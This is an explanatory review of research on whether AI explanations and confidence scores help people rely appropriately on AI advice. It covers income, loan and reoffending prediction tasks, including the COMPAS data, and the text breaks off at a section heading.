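# Explanations and trust in AI advice: what studies of medical diagnosis, reoffending and income prediction show about other decisions

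## How studies measure trust in AI advice, and what it means for a result to transfer

When a bank, hospital or court uses an AI system to help with a decision, the system usually gives a prediction or recommendation, called AI advice, and a person makes the decision. For example, a doctor may see a system's reading of a chest X-ray before deciding on a diagnosis, and a judge may see a risk score before ruling on bail. Researchers call this arrangement human-AI decision-making.

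Organisations keep a person in charge partly so that someone can catch the AI system's mistakes. That person has to follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is difficult if they see only the answer. An explanation is information supplied with the advice about why the system gave it, such as which inputs mattered most or which past cases were similar. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the reasons behind the advice are bad.

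Many studies have tested that hope. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) summarises the designs of more than 100 papers on how people decide with AI help, a large portion of them about explanations. Much of this work asks people to diagnose patients, or to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, what someone earns (sometimes from old census forms) or whether they will repay a loan. The participants are often online volunteers, but most readers of these papers want to know what will happen when other people make other decisions. The answer depends first on what the studies measured.

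### The usual experiment

A participant reads a short description of a case, such as a defendant's age, current charge and prior arrests, and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the police will arrest the defendant again within two years. Before answering, they see the AI's answer. The researchers randomly assign whether an explanation comes with it, and which kind. After the last case, participants usually fill in a questionnaire. The researchers know how every case turned out, so they can score both the participant and the AI.

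*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) outlines a typical experiment. Two hundred people judge 20 defendants each, half of them with one kind of explanation and half with another, and earn 50 cents for every correct final decision. This yields 4,000 decisions.

Studies differ in when the advice appears. In a two-step design, participants first answer alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. In a one-step design, the case and the advice appear together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found two-step designs in 20 and one-step designs in four (some studies used both). The two-step design lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions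 include no independent first judgement, and that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. A result from one design might not hold in the other, even with the same people and the same cases.

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay participants, meaning people without professional training in the task. Seven used a simulated AI, whose answers and explanations the researchers wrote or arranged themselves. Simulation gives researchers full control over how often the AI errs and on which cases, but the errors may be nothing like those of a working system.

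### Three kinds of task and where their data come from

Medical tasks are the most varied. Some give the participant a list of symptoms, and others a scan or a tissue sample. Most need training that lay participants do not have.

Reoffending studies often use the COMPAS data, named after a commercial tool that turns a defendant's questionnaire answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods note to an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. The reporters believed they had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people whom the county had scored before trial. In these data, reoffending means a new arrest, so crimes that led to no arrest do not count.

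ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75% of them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a larger problem. The reporters applied the two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but forgot to apply it to those who did. The file therefore includes some reoffenders it should have left out, and its overall reoffending rate (45% in ProPublica's table) is too high.

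The standard source for income prediction studies is the Adult census data, which comes from 1994 US census records. Participants see details such as a person's age, education and occupation, and predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Lai and colleagues call this threshold outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Loan studies use a closely related task, predicting whether an applicant will repay the loan.

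In reoffending, income and loan tasks, events in the world determine the right answer, rather than expert opinion. In their survey, Lai and colleagues contrast these tasks with ones like recognising a horse in a photograph, where human judgement defines the right answer and people rarely need help. The difference matters for explanations because a person can see at a glance that a system has mistaken a horse for a train, but may be unable to tell whether an odd pattern in arrest records is real or a fluke. One reason reoffending, income and loan tasks are so common, according to the survey, is simply that the datasets were available.

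### What an explanation looks like

The forms below recur throughout the literature. The examples are simplified.

| Form | What the person sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | How much each input pushed the prediction up or down | Four prior arrests raised the risk; being 52 lowered it |
| Example-based | Similar past cases, often with their true outcomes | Three past borrowers with similar income and debts, two of whom repaid |
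| Counterfactual | What change in the input would have changed the prediction | With $10,000 more income, the system would have approved the loan |
| Heatmap | An image overlay on the regions that most influenced the prediction | A chest X-ray with a red patch over the lower left lung |
| Rule-based | An if-then statement that covers the case | If a person is under 25 and has more than three prior arrests, predict a new arrest |
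| Ordinary language | A reason in sentences | The fever and the recent travel suggest dengue |

Many studies also show participants a confidence score, the system's stated probability that a given prediction is correct. Like an explanation, the score is meant to help people decide when to follow the advice, but it gives no reasons. It is only as useful as it is accurate, and Lai and colleagues note that some deep learning models are overconfident.

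Two explanations that look the same can be produced in different ways. For a simple statistical model, researchers can read the weight of each input directly from the formula. For a complex model, they need a second procedure. A common one, LIME, fits a simple linear model that approximates the complex one for cases similar to the one being explained. Another, SHAP, calculates how much the prediction changes when each input is added to the others, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Both procedures approximate the model, so an explanation can mislead even when the prediction is right.

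### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is an attitude, measured by how much people say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often their final decisions follow the advice. Some studies call both "trust", which causes a good deal of confusion.

Trust in a system and reliance on its advice don't always go together. Someone with no time to think may follow a system they distrust, while someone who rates a system highly may still overrule it because they feel surer of their own judgement in the case at hand. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Trust scores are also hard to compare across studies because, as Lai and colleagues found, researchers often wrote their own survey items and did not publish them. When an explanation raises stated trust, it has changed how people feel about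 the system, but researchers need separate evidence to show that it changed or improved people's decisions.

### One set of decisions, several verdicts

High reliance is good only if the advice is good, so researchers classify reliance by whether the advice was right. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Studies measure these in different ways, and an invented example shows how much the differences matter.

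Suppose a person judges 100 two-option cases in a two-step design. The AI is right in 75 cases, and the person alone is right in 65.

| AI advice | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answer follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 5 |

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) treats following incorrect advice as overreliance. This person followed 20 of 25 wrong pieces of advice, so their overreliance rate is 80%. Raees and Papangelis call this measure the traditional view and found it in ten of their 22 studies.

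But in 15 of those 20 cases, the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the advice, and counts only the disagreements. On that approach, which another ten of the 22 studies share, the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in five of ten cases, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for overreliance that divides those same five cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 17%.

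So the same set of decisions yields a figure of 80%, 50% or 17%, depending on how overreliance is calculated. All three figures are correct, but a reader who compares the 80% from one paper with the 17% from another will wrongly conclude that people behaved differently.

Trust calibration means relying more on the system in cases where it is more likely to be right. The person in the example followed 87% of the right advice (65 of 75) and 80% of the wrong advice, so their calibration is weak. Some authors use similar terms for how closely people's ratings of a system match its actual performance, which is a separate measure that requires a questionnaire.

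Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Here the final answers are right in 70 cases, more than the person's 65 but fewer than the AI's 75, so performance is not complementary. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be more accurate than the AI's. The two definitions give the same result whenever the AI alone does better than the person alone, as it does here.

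### How much people rely, and on which cases

The example also shows an apparent contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in published work. The person would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests underreliance. Yet 20 of the 30 final errors came from following wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to this definition, which judges each decision by an outcome the person could not have known.

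Its alternative starts from the disagreements. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that the AI's answer differs from their own:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The person in the example went with the AI in 15 of 30 disagreements, or 50%. To judge whether that is too high or too low, Guo and colleagues compare it with how often an ideal decision-maker would go with the AI. This decision-maker sees the same case, advice and first answer, and knows how often the AI and the person are each right in cases of that kind. Overreliance means relying on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, and underreliance means relying on it less.

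Suppose the case details sort the 30 disagreements into 20 where the AI is right 80% of the time and ten where it is right 40% of the time. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first group and keeps the person's own answer in the second, which gives an expected 16 + 6 = 22 right answers. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 20 out of 30, or 67%. The person's level is 50%, so they underrely on the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues would classify the same behaviour as overreliance, because they compare the share of all advice a person follows (here 85%) with the AI's accuracy (75%).

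The real person got 15 of the 30 right, seven fewer than the ideal. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 15 times would do so only in the first group and expect 19 right answers. Guo and colleagues call the drop from 22 to 19 reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too seldom or too often. They call the remaining drop, from 19 to 15, discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is might fix reliance loss, but discrimination loss calls for something that helps them tell good advice from bad in each case.

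In this framework, most explanations give the ideal decision-maker nothing new, because they are computed from the case and the advice, which that decision-maker already has. They can still help real people, who do not know how the AI's errors are distributed and may not make good use of the information on the screen. The possible gain may also be small. Always following the AI would produce 20 right answers in those 30 cases and perfect judgement would produce 22, so even a flawless explanation could add only two correct decisions per hundred to what the AI achieves alone. Complementary performance would be hard to show in a study with so small a margin, whatever participants were shown.

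The method needs people's independent answers, which one-step studies do not collect. Also, where every case is unique, as with text documents, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in cases of the same kind and can only give an upper and a lower bound.

### Why the same behaviour can raise accuracy in one study and not in another

Most papers report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, and accuracy then depends on just three numbers. Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases in the study, p the rate at which people agree with the AI when it is right, and q the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. Then:

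accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The first term covers right advice that people followed, and the second covers wrong advice that they rejected. In the example above, 0.75 × 0.867 + 0.25 × 0.20 gives the expected 0.70.

Now suppose an explanation makes people more willing to agree with the AI across the board, so that p and q both rise by the same amount d. The first term grows by a × d and the second shrinks by (1 − a) × d. The net change is:

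a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

For a rise of 10 percentage points in both rates:

| AI accuracy (a) | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | +2 points |
| 50% | none |

In all three rows, people agree with the AI more often but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. A researcher using a 75% accurate AI could still report that explanations improve decisions, while another using a 50% accurate AI could report that they are useless. Below 50%, explanations would make decisions worse. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope, 2a − 1, for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. The derivation above shows that it holds for any starting rates, provided agreement with right and wrong advice rises by the same amount.

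The COMPAS score's accuracy is also in this range, according to ProPublica's figures. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending, the score was right for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%. At that rate, the same 10-point rise in agreement would add about three points to accuracy.

When an explanation changes the two rates by different amounts, it can raise final accuracy with one AI and lower it with another. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with right advice by 4 points and agreement with wrong advice by 10, so people get worse at telling right advice from wrong. Final accuracy still rises by half a point (3 − 2.5) if the AI is 75% accurate, but falls by 1.6 points (2.4 − 4) if the AI is 60% accurate.

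Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how an explanation affected people. The two agreement rates are more informative, and studies that report them separately are much easier to compare. However, the formula assumes that p and q stay the same when a changes, whereas people who notice that a system errs often may well rely on it less. It also fails when there are more than two options, since a person can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

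### What it means for a result to transfer

A finding transfers when it holds in another task, group or setting, but researchers can mean different things by "holds". In the weakest sense, only the direction of the effect must be the same, so if explanations increased overreliance in one study, they also increase it in the next. A stronger sense requires the effect to be about the same number of points, and a hospital would need this to forecast its own error rate. A finding's mechanism can also transfer, meaning that people respond to the explanation in the same way and for the same reason, even if the effect on the final score differs.

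The same mechanism can produce opposite results in different settings. If people treat any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, they will agree with it more in every setting, and the formula above gives a gain when the AI is good and a loss when it is bad. If people check the explanation against what they know about the subject, the effect should depend on how much they know. A doctor might catch a bad explanation of a diagnosis that a lay participant would accept.

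Settings differ in at least five ways that could affect whether a result transfers. Tasks differ in whether the right answer comes from human judgement or from later events, and in how well people do them unaided. The people differ too, most obviously in training, and Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether results from online workers would generalise to judges or doctors. The form of explanation may also change, as when a study of feature weights in a table informs the design of heatmaps on scans. The stakes can differ as well. An online participant who misjudges a defendant loses 50 cents, and some researchers hold that trust can be studied only where the person has something real to lose. The fifth difference is the AI's accuracy, and it is the only one whose direct effect on the score can be calculated in advance.

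Real comparisons rarely change only one of these. Going from an online reoffending experiment to a hospital ward changes all five at once, so if the results differ, nobody can say which change was responsible. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, argue that the field has largely overlooked the need to replicate realistic decision-making scenarios. The most informative evidence on transfer comes from studies that hold most of the set-up fixed and vary one part of it, and from pairs of studies that report both agreement rates, which lets readers remove the effect of the AI's accuracy before comparing what people did.

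## Experiments on predicting income and loan repayment

Later studies of income prediction often refer back to an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They tested whether a confidence score or an explanation would help people tell good AI advice from bad. They wanted a task that people and the AI could do about equally well, so that always following the AI would not be the obvious choice.

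### A confidence score that changed trust but not accuracy

The researchers recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and asked them to predict whether individuals in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Few people know much about incomes in 1994, so an extra column showed how many people in ten with each attribute value earned more than $50,000 (5 for executive or managerial jobs and 2 for private-sector employment).

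Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40. In each case they answered alone, saw the AI's output, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. They then learned whether each answer was right. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

The AI's confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues divided this range into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each, which gave them many more uncertain cases than a random draw would have. The AI was right in 84% of ordinary test cases but only 75% of the selected cases. If its confidence scores were accurate, we would expect about 75%, since that is the average of the five bands' midpoints.

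Only some participants saw the confidence score. Some saw the AI's prediction, while others had to decide without seeing it whether to hand over the case. For half of the participants, the AI lacked the most important attribute, marital status, and the researchers told them so. This made eight combinations, with nine people in each.

The main measure was the switch percentage. For people who saw the AI's prediction, this is the same as Guo and colleagues' reliance level, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. For people who didn't see the prediction, it is the share of cases they handed over to the AI. The researchers also recorded the agreement percentage, the share of all final answers that matched the AI's.

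Without the confidence score, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was sure or not. With the score, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and about as often as without it when confidence was lower. The pattern was the same for people who could not see the prediction. The score improved trust calibration, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People working alone got 65% of cases right and the AI got 75%. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with AI help did not beat the AI on its least confident cases.

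### Errors in the same places

In a two-option task, exactly one side is right whenever a person and the AI disagree. It follows that:

AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = d × (2w − 1)

Here d is the share of cases in which the participant and the AI disagree, and w is the share of those disagreements in which the AI is right. Participants were on average less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, so w was above one half even when the AI's confidence was barely above 50%. Someone who knew only the AI's confidence score would have done best by switching to its answer every time, for an accuracy of 75%. Keeping one's own answer when the AI was unsure tended to lower accuracy in this task, even though it looks like good calibration.

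Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI had largely the same error boundaries, meaning that the cases the AI was likely to get wrong were also the ones people were likely to get wrong. The amount of overlap limits what any aid can achieve. Take the accuracies in this study, 65% and 75%, and imagine someone who always picks the right answer when either side has it:

| How the errors overlap | Cases both get wrong | Best possible joint accuracy |
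|---|---|---|
| The person also misses every case the AI misses | 25% | 75% |
| The errors are unrelated | 9% | 91% |
| They never miss the same case | 0% | 100% |

The evidence that participants and the AI tended to err on the same cases is indirect. It comes from accuracy at different levels of AI confidence, and Zhang and colleagues offer the idea as a possible reason for their result. The idea is plausible because participants saw the same eight attributes as the AI, with statistics from the same census file. When a good model is only 55% confident, people with similar profiles split almost evenly between high and low earners, and there is little on the form to show which group a person belongs to. Taking marital status away from the AI did not change this much, since the reduced model was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases. To catch the AI's mistakes, participants would have needed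 information from outside the form. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to be more useful where people have such knowledge, but they did not test this.

### An explanation tested on nine people

In the second experiment, nine new people saw the AI's prediction and a bar chart, made with SHAP, of how far each attribute pushed the prediction toward an income above or below $50,000. The researchers hoped that people would take a chart in which no attribute stood out as a warning that the prediction might be wrong. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen the confidence score.

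People with the explanation switched about as often as people with only the prediction, and no more often when the AI was confident. Their final accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly so.

With nine people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was at least about 1.4 standard deviations. Chance alone makes a person's score on 40 cases vary by about 7 percentage points, so the explanation would have had to change accuracy by around ten points to be detected reliably. The study could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit, or a harm of the same size. It also recruited the explanation group in a separate round, so the comparison was not randomized.

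On this task, the confidence score had a large enough effect on switching to be detected even in groups this small. People who saw the score, a single number, switched significantly more than people who saw the explanation, a chart of eight bars. This does not mean that explanations have no effect on trust calibration.

The paper offers a reasonable guess about why the chart failed. To see from it that the AI was uncertain, a person had to add up the bars on each side and notice that the totals were close. People without training in machine learning may instead have looked at the longest bar and asked whether it made sense. Marital status was often the longest bar, and it looks like a sensible reason to predict a high income whether the AI is 55% or 95% confident.

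### Why explanations seemed to help with fake hotel reviews

An earlier study, Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), appeared to show the opposite. Lai and Tan asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from a travel website, and paid writers wrote the fake ones. Without help from a model, the workers were right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. A simple model that gave each word a weight was right 87% of the time.

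Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw the ten most heavily weighted words shaded in blue, with darker shading for greater weight, or two similar reviews whose true labels the researchers knew. One group saw shading on random words. These are the rates that Lai and Tan report:

| What participants saw | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Final accuracy |
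|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Prediction and random shading | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Prediction and real shading | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% |

Real shading raised final accuracy by more than ten points, which looks like a success. But it raised agreement with right and wrong advice by almost the same amount, 14.3 and 14.1 points. The gap between the two rates was about five points with or without it, so people had become no better at spotting the model's mistakes. They simply agreed more, with a model that was usually right. The accuracy identity reproduces the gain:

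0.87 × 14.3 − 0.13 × 14.1 = 10.6 points

Much of the extra agreement did not depend on the content of the explanation. Overall agreement rose from 64.4% to 78.7% with real shading and to 73.4% with random shading. It also rose, to 74.5%, when the researchers falsely told people that the model was about 50% accurate, but only to 66.8% when they added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

Zhang and colleagues noticed the equal rise in both rates and argued that it paid off because the AI was so much better than people at this task. This is right, but it explains only part of the difference between the studies. With an AI that is 75% accurate, as in the income task, the same change in behaviour would still add:

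0.75 × 14.3 − 0.25 × 14.1 = 7.2 points

The AI's accuracy therefore accounts for just over three of the ten points. Either participants in the income task also responded differently to the explanation, or they responded in the same way and the sample was too small to show it.

The studies' designs give some reason to expect people to respond differently. Lai and Tan used a one-step design, while the income task had two steps. In the income task, a first answer that matched the AI's automatically became final, so an explanation could affect only the cases where people had disagreed with the AI. If they disagreed in a third of cases, the switch percentage would have to rise by 42 points to raise overall agreement by 14. Participants in the income task had also practised on 20 cases, compared with three in Lai and Tan's study, and had some skill of their own. Lai and Tan doubted that their results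 would carry over to bail or medical decisions, and said that the field lacked a framework for comparing tasks.

### Telling people where the AI tends to err

If a chart of reasons does not warn people about likely mistakes, a more direct approach is to tell them where the AI usually goes wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 participants. They saw 2018 survey records from California and predicted whether each person in the records earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%).

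The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Such a tree sorts people into groups by their attributes and shows in which groups the errors cluster, so it could in principle give reasons for doubt. But this one had 517 nodes, and the researchers thought that even the path leading to a single case would overwhelm participants. They showed only the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, next to its overall accuracy. This was much closer to a confidence score than to an explanation, though the study is sometimes described as a test of explanations. The tree was also right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had erred.

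| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

The groups shown a case-specific number did significantly better than the group without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI's 80%, by at most one decision in 40, which makes this a rare example of complementary performance. The group without AI took part in a separate batch, so the group that saw only the prediction is a fairer comparison. People shown the confidence score did 3.5 points better than that group, and people shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases did 2.5 points better. The paper does not report a significance test for either difference.

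Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. When the number was suitably low, the odds that a participant followed the wrong advice were about 40% lower with either aid than with the prediction alone. When it was misleadingly high, those odds were nearly three times as great with the confidence score and nearly twice as great with accuracy on similar cases. Across all eight errors, these effects roughly cancelled out, and neither aid significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. The aids helped because people followed right advice more often.

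In this study, accuracy on similar cases may have calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score did, but the difference was not significant. People acted on the number they were shown whether or not it was accurate, so a bank that showed its staff overconfident scores could make their worst errors more common.

These results are compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that showing the confidence score did not raise accuracy. Their first experiment compared 36 people who saw the score with 36 who did not, enough to reliably detect a gain of about five points but not one of 3.5. The tasks also differed. In California, people alone were almost as accurate as the AI, so the AI cannot have been right in a large majority of their disagreements. That gave people more to gain from knowing when to overrule it.

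### Loan approval, four kinds of explanation and the enjoyment of thinking

Studies of income prediction mostly test feature-based explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation on loan applications. They divided 288 lay participants among six conditions: no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with an example-based, feature-based, rule-based or counterfactual explanation. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's confidence and its accuracy on test data (83%). After eight practice cases, participants accepted or rejected eight applications, and those with AI help saw its advice from the start.

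Participants in this study scored a point when their answer matched the recorded decision to "accept" or "reject" a loan application. Nobody checked whether the borrowers later repaid their loans, so the study did not test how well participants could predict repayment.

No explanation raised accuracy enough to pass the study's threshold for significance, and no two conditions differed reliably. The choice of cases made it difficult to raise accuracy, because the researchers deliberately included many errors and the AI was right in only five of the eight cases (62.5%). At that rate, an explanation that made people agree with the AI ten percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would raise their accuracy by only 2.5 points.

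The AI's confidence was misleading in this set of cases, because its high-confidence advice was right in two cases out of four and its low-confidence advice in three out of four. Participants still followed the high-confidence advice more often, 84% of the time compared with 61% for the low-confidence advice. Overall they agreed with 69% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice, and got 52% of cases correct, fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation. These figures are averages over just eight applications, so they are better evidence of how far people will follow a confident AI than of how loan advice usually turns out.

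Counterfactual explanations gave the most promising result. In an exploratory analysis, they were associated with higher accuracy, but the advantage almost disappeared in cases where the AI was right, so it seems to have come from participants rejecting wrong advice. If so, these explanations helped in the way explanations are supposed to, which the shading in the hotel study did not. But the AI was wrong in only three of the eight cases. Participants also found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature-based ones, so a designer who went by people's preferences might have dropped them.

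Cau and Spano also tested whether explanations help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a personality trait called need for cognition that is measured by questionnaire. They expected high scorers to benefit more, but found no difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 146 participants in the loan study with data from 96 people who had screened job applicants. They compared explanations of the individual case, such as feature contributions, with rules or summaries of how the model behaves. When the AI was right, people with an explanation of the individual case were more likely to follow its advice. By the paper's regression, this raised accuracy from about 49% to 59% on low-confidence cases.

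When the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect seemed to depend on personality. Explanations of the individual case made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the error and people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it. The paper suggests that people who enjoy thinking may reason their way into accepting a bad answer. The evidence is thin. It rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of .041, and the loan study contained only one case of this type. The reported numbers also conflict, since the text puts the rate of copying between 11% and 28%, but the regression coefficients imply rates between about 62% and 81%. These results don't justify a lender tailoring explanations to its employees' personalities.

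### Does guessing a stranger's income stand in for a credit decision?

Behzad and colleagues chose income prediction partly because it needs no expert knowledge, which makes it easy to recruit participants. This is also one of the main ways it differs from lending. A loan officer may have years of experience, a file of documents and a chance to question the applicant. An officer with these advantages is less likely to miss the same cases as the AI, so a good explanation or confidence score could help more. Results from people who know only what is on the form may therefore understate how useful such aids could be to a professional.

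The inputs also differ. The profiles in the study by Zhang and colleagues included race and sex, and the most important attribute was marital status. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on any of these grounds. Participants in the experiment had good reason to predict a high income when they saw a long bar next to "married", but a bank employee who saw the same bar would have reason to reject the advice and report the system. None of the income studies described here gave people a reason to object to advice that was accurate but unlawful.

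In the income experiments, wrongly guessing "high" is as bad as wrongly guessing "low", but a lender's errors can also differ in cost. If a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults, lending makes sense only when the chance of repayment is above five in six, or about 83%. If the AI predicts repayment with 75% confidence, the loan officer should turn the applicant down, even though the prediction is probably right. An experiment that scored only accuracy would usually count this sensible decision as underreliance.

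Participants in both income studies also found out after every case whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People who get no feedback have less chance to notice an AI's errors, or to notice that its explanations look the same whether it is right or wrong. Small bonuses also don't recreate the pressure of the job. Cau and Spano describe their loan task as high-stakes because they paid £0.12 for each correct decision, but a perfect score earned less than a pound. Zhang and colleagues list the contrived task and the lack of responsibility among the limits of their study.

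In *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI and Task Performance*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) studied a task closer to a lending decision. Non-experts used an AI assistant to invest in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to each other through a website. Some also received knowledge that experts consider important for such decisions. These participants trusted the assistant less and followed it less often when it was wrong. This is consistent with outside knowledge helping people catch errors, but their investments did no better overall.

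In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), feature-based explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, and the change carried over to related decisions. People were also more inclined to accept explanations that fitted what they already believed. Neither group of participants assessed real credit applications; lay people played an abstract investment game, and property professionals estimated asking prices for apartments. Still, a loan officer who reads such explanations every day might come to judge applicants differently even when the AI is switched off, and experiments that score each decision separately would not detect this.

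The choice of task is the easiest of these differences to test. Alufaisan and colleagues tested it by studying both income prediction and reoffending, and Green and Chen by studying both loans and pretrial risk.

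## Experiments on predicting reoffending

Reoffending became a standard task largely because of one public dataset and the argument over it. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not, according to *Algorithmic fairness*. Researchers could turn the data behind that report into short descriptions that anyone can read. The task also resembles a real use of AI advice. About a third of US counties use algorithmic risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, according to Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai's *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023).

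Reoffending is a future event, and two people with identical records may go on to behave differently, so even the best predictions are often wrong. The data also measure reoffending only by new arrests, so people from a neighbourhood that police patrol heavily will look more likely to reoffend. A participant who suspects this may have a good reason to reject a score that is correct according to the data.

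The errors also matter morally. Wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend (a false positive) may keep a harmless person in jail, and wrongly predicting that they will not (a false negative) may put other people in danger. People disagree about which error is worse, and about whether a system should be allowed to consider facts such as race.

### What people can predict without help

The usual baseline comes from Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which did not test AI advice. They showed 400 online workers descriptions of 50 defendants each from the COMPAS data, including age, sex, current charge and past offences, and told them after each prediction whether it was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Pooling the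 participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). But judges usually make bail decisions alone, so the 62% for individuals is the better baseline for studies of advice.

People and COMPAS also made similar errors. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both had false positive rates close to 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white defendants. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel says the likely cause was prior crimes, which black people in the US are more likely to have on record.

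Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only age and number of previous convictions, and it predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 facts. If two visible facts provide most of the useful information, a list of the AI's reasons can add little to what participants already see.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with 64% accuracy for participants who received feedback and 62% for those who did not. They then asked participants to predict violent crime instead. In the original data, 48% of defendants were arrested again for some crime, but only 11% for a violent one. COMPAS was 89% accurate at predicting violent crime, about the same as predicting that nobody would reoffend violently. Participants were 83% accurate with feedback and only 60% without it, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent reoffending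 was.

The AI's lead over unaided people was therefore one point in one version of the task and 29 points in another, with the same kind of participants and data from the same county. AI advice has much more room to improve people's predictions in the second version. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have used Dressel and Farid's comparison to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people. That argument holds only for conditions like those of the original experiment.

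Lin and colleagues also gave some participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, using records from two other states. A statistical model ranked people by risk more accurately when it had these facts, but participants improved little or not at all. In one dataset, the half of the people whom participants ranked riskiest included 58% of the reoffenders, while the half the model ranked riskiest included 80%. These lay participants therefore gained little or nothing from extra information, which should in principle help people catch an AI's mistakes, as it might for a loan officer with a full file.

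### What people do with a bare risk score

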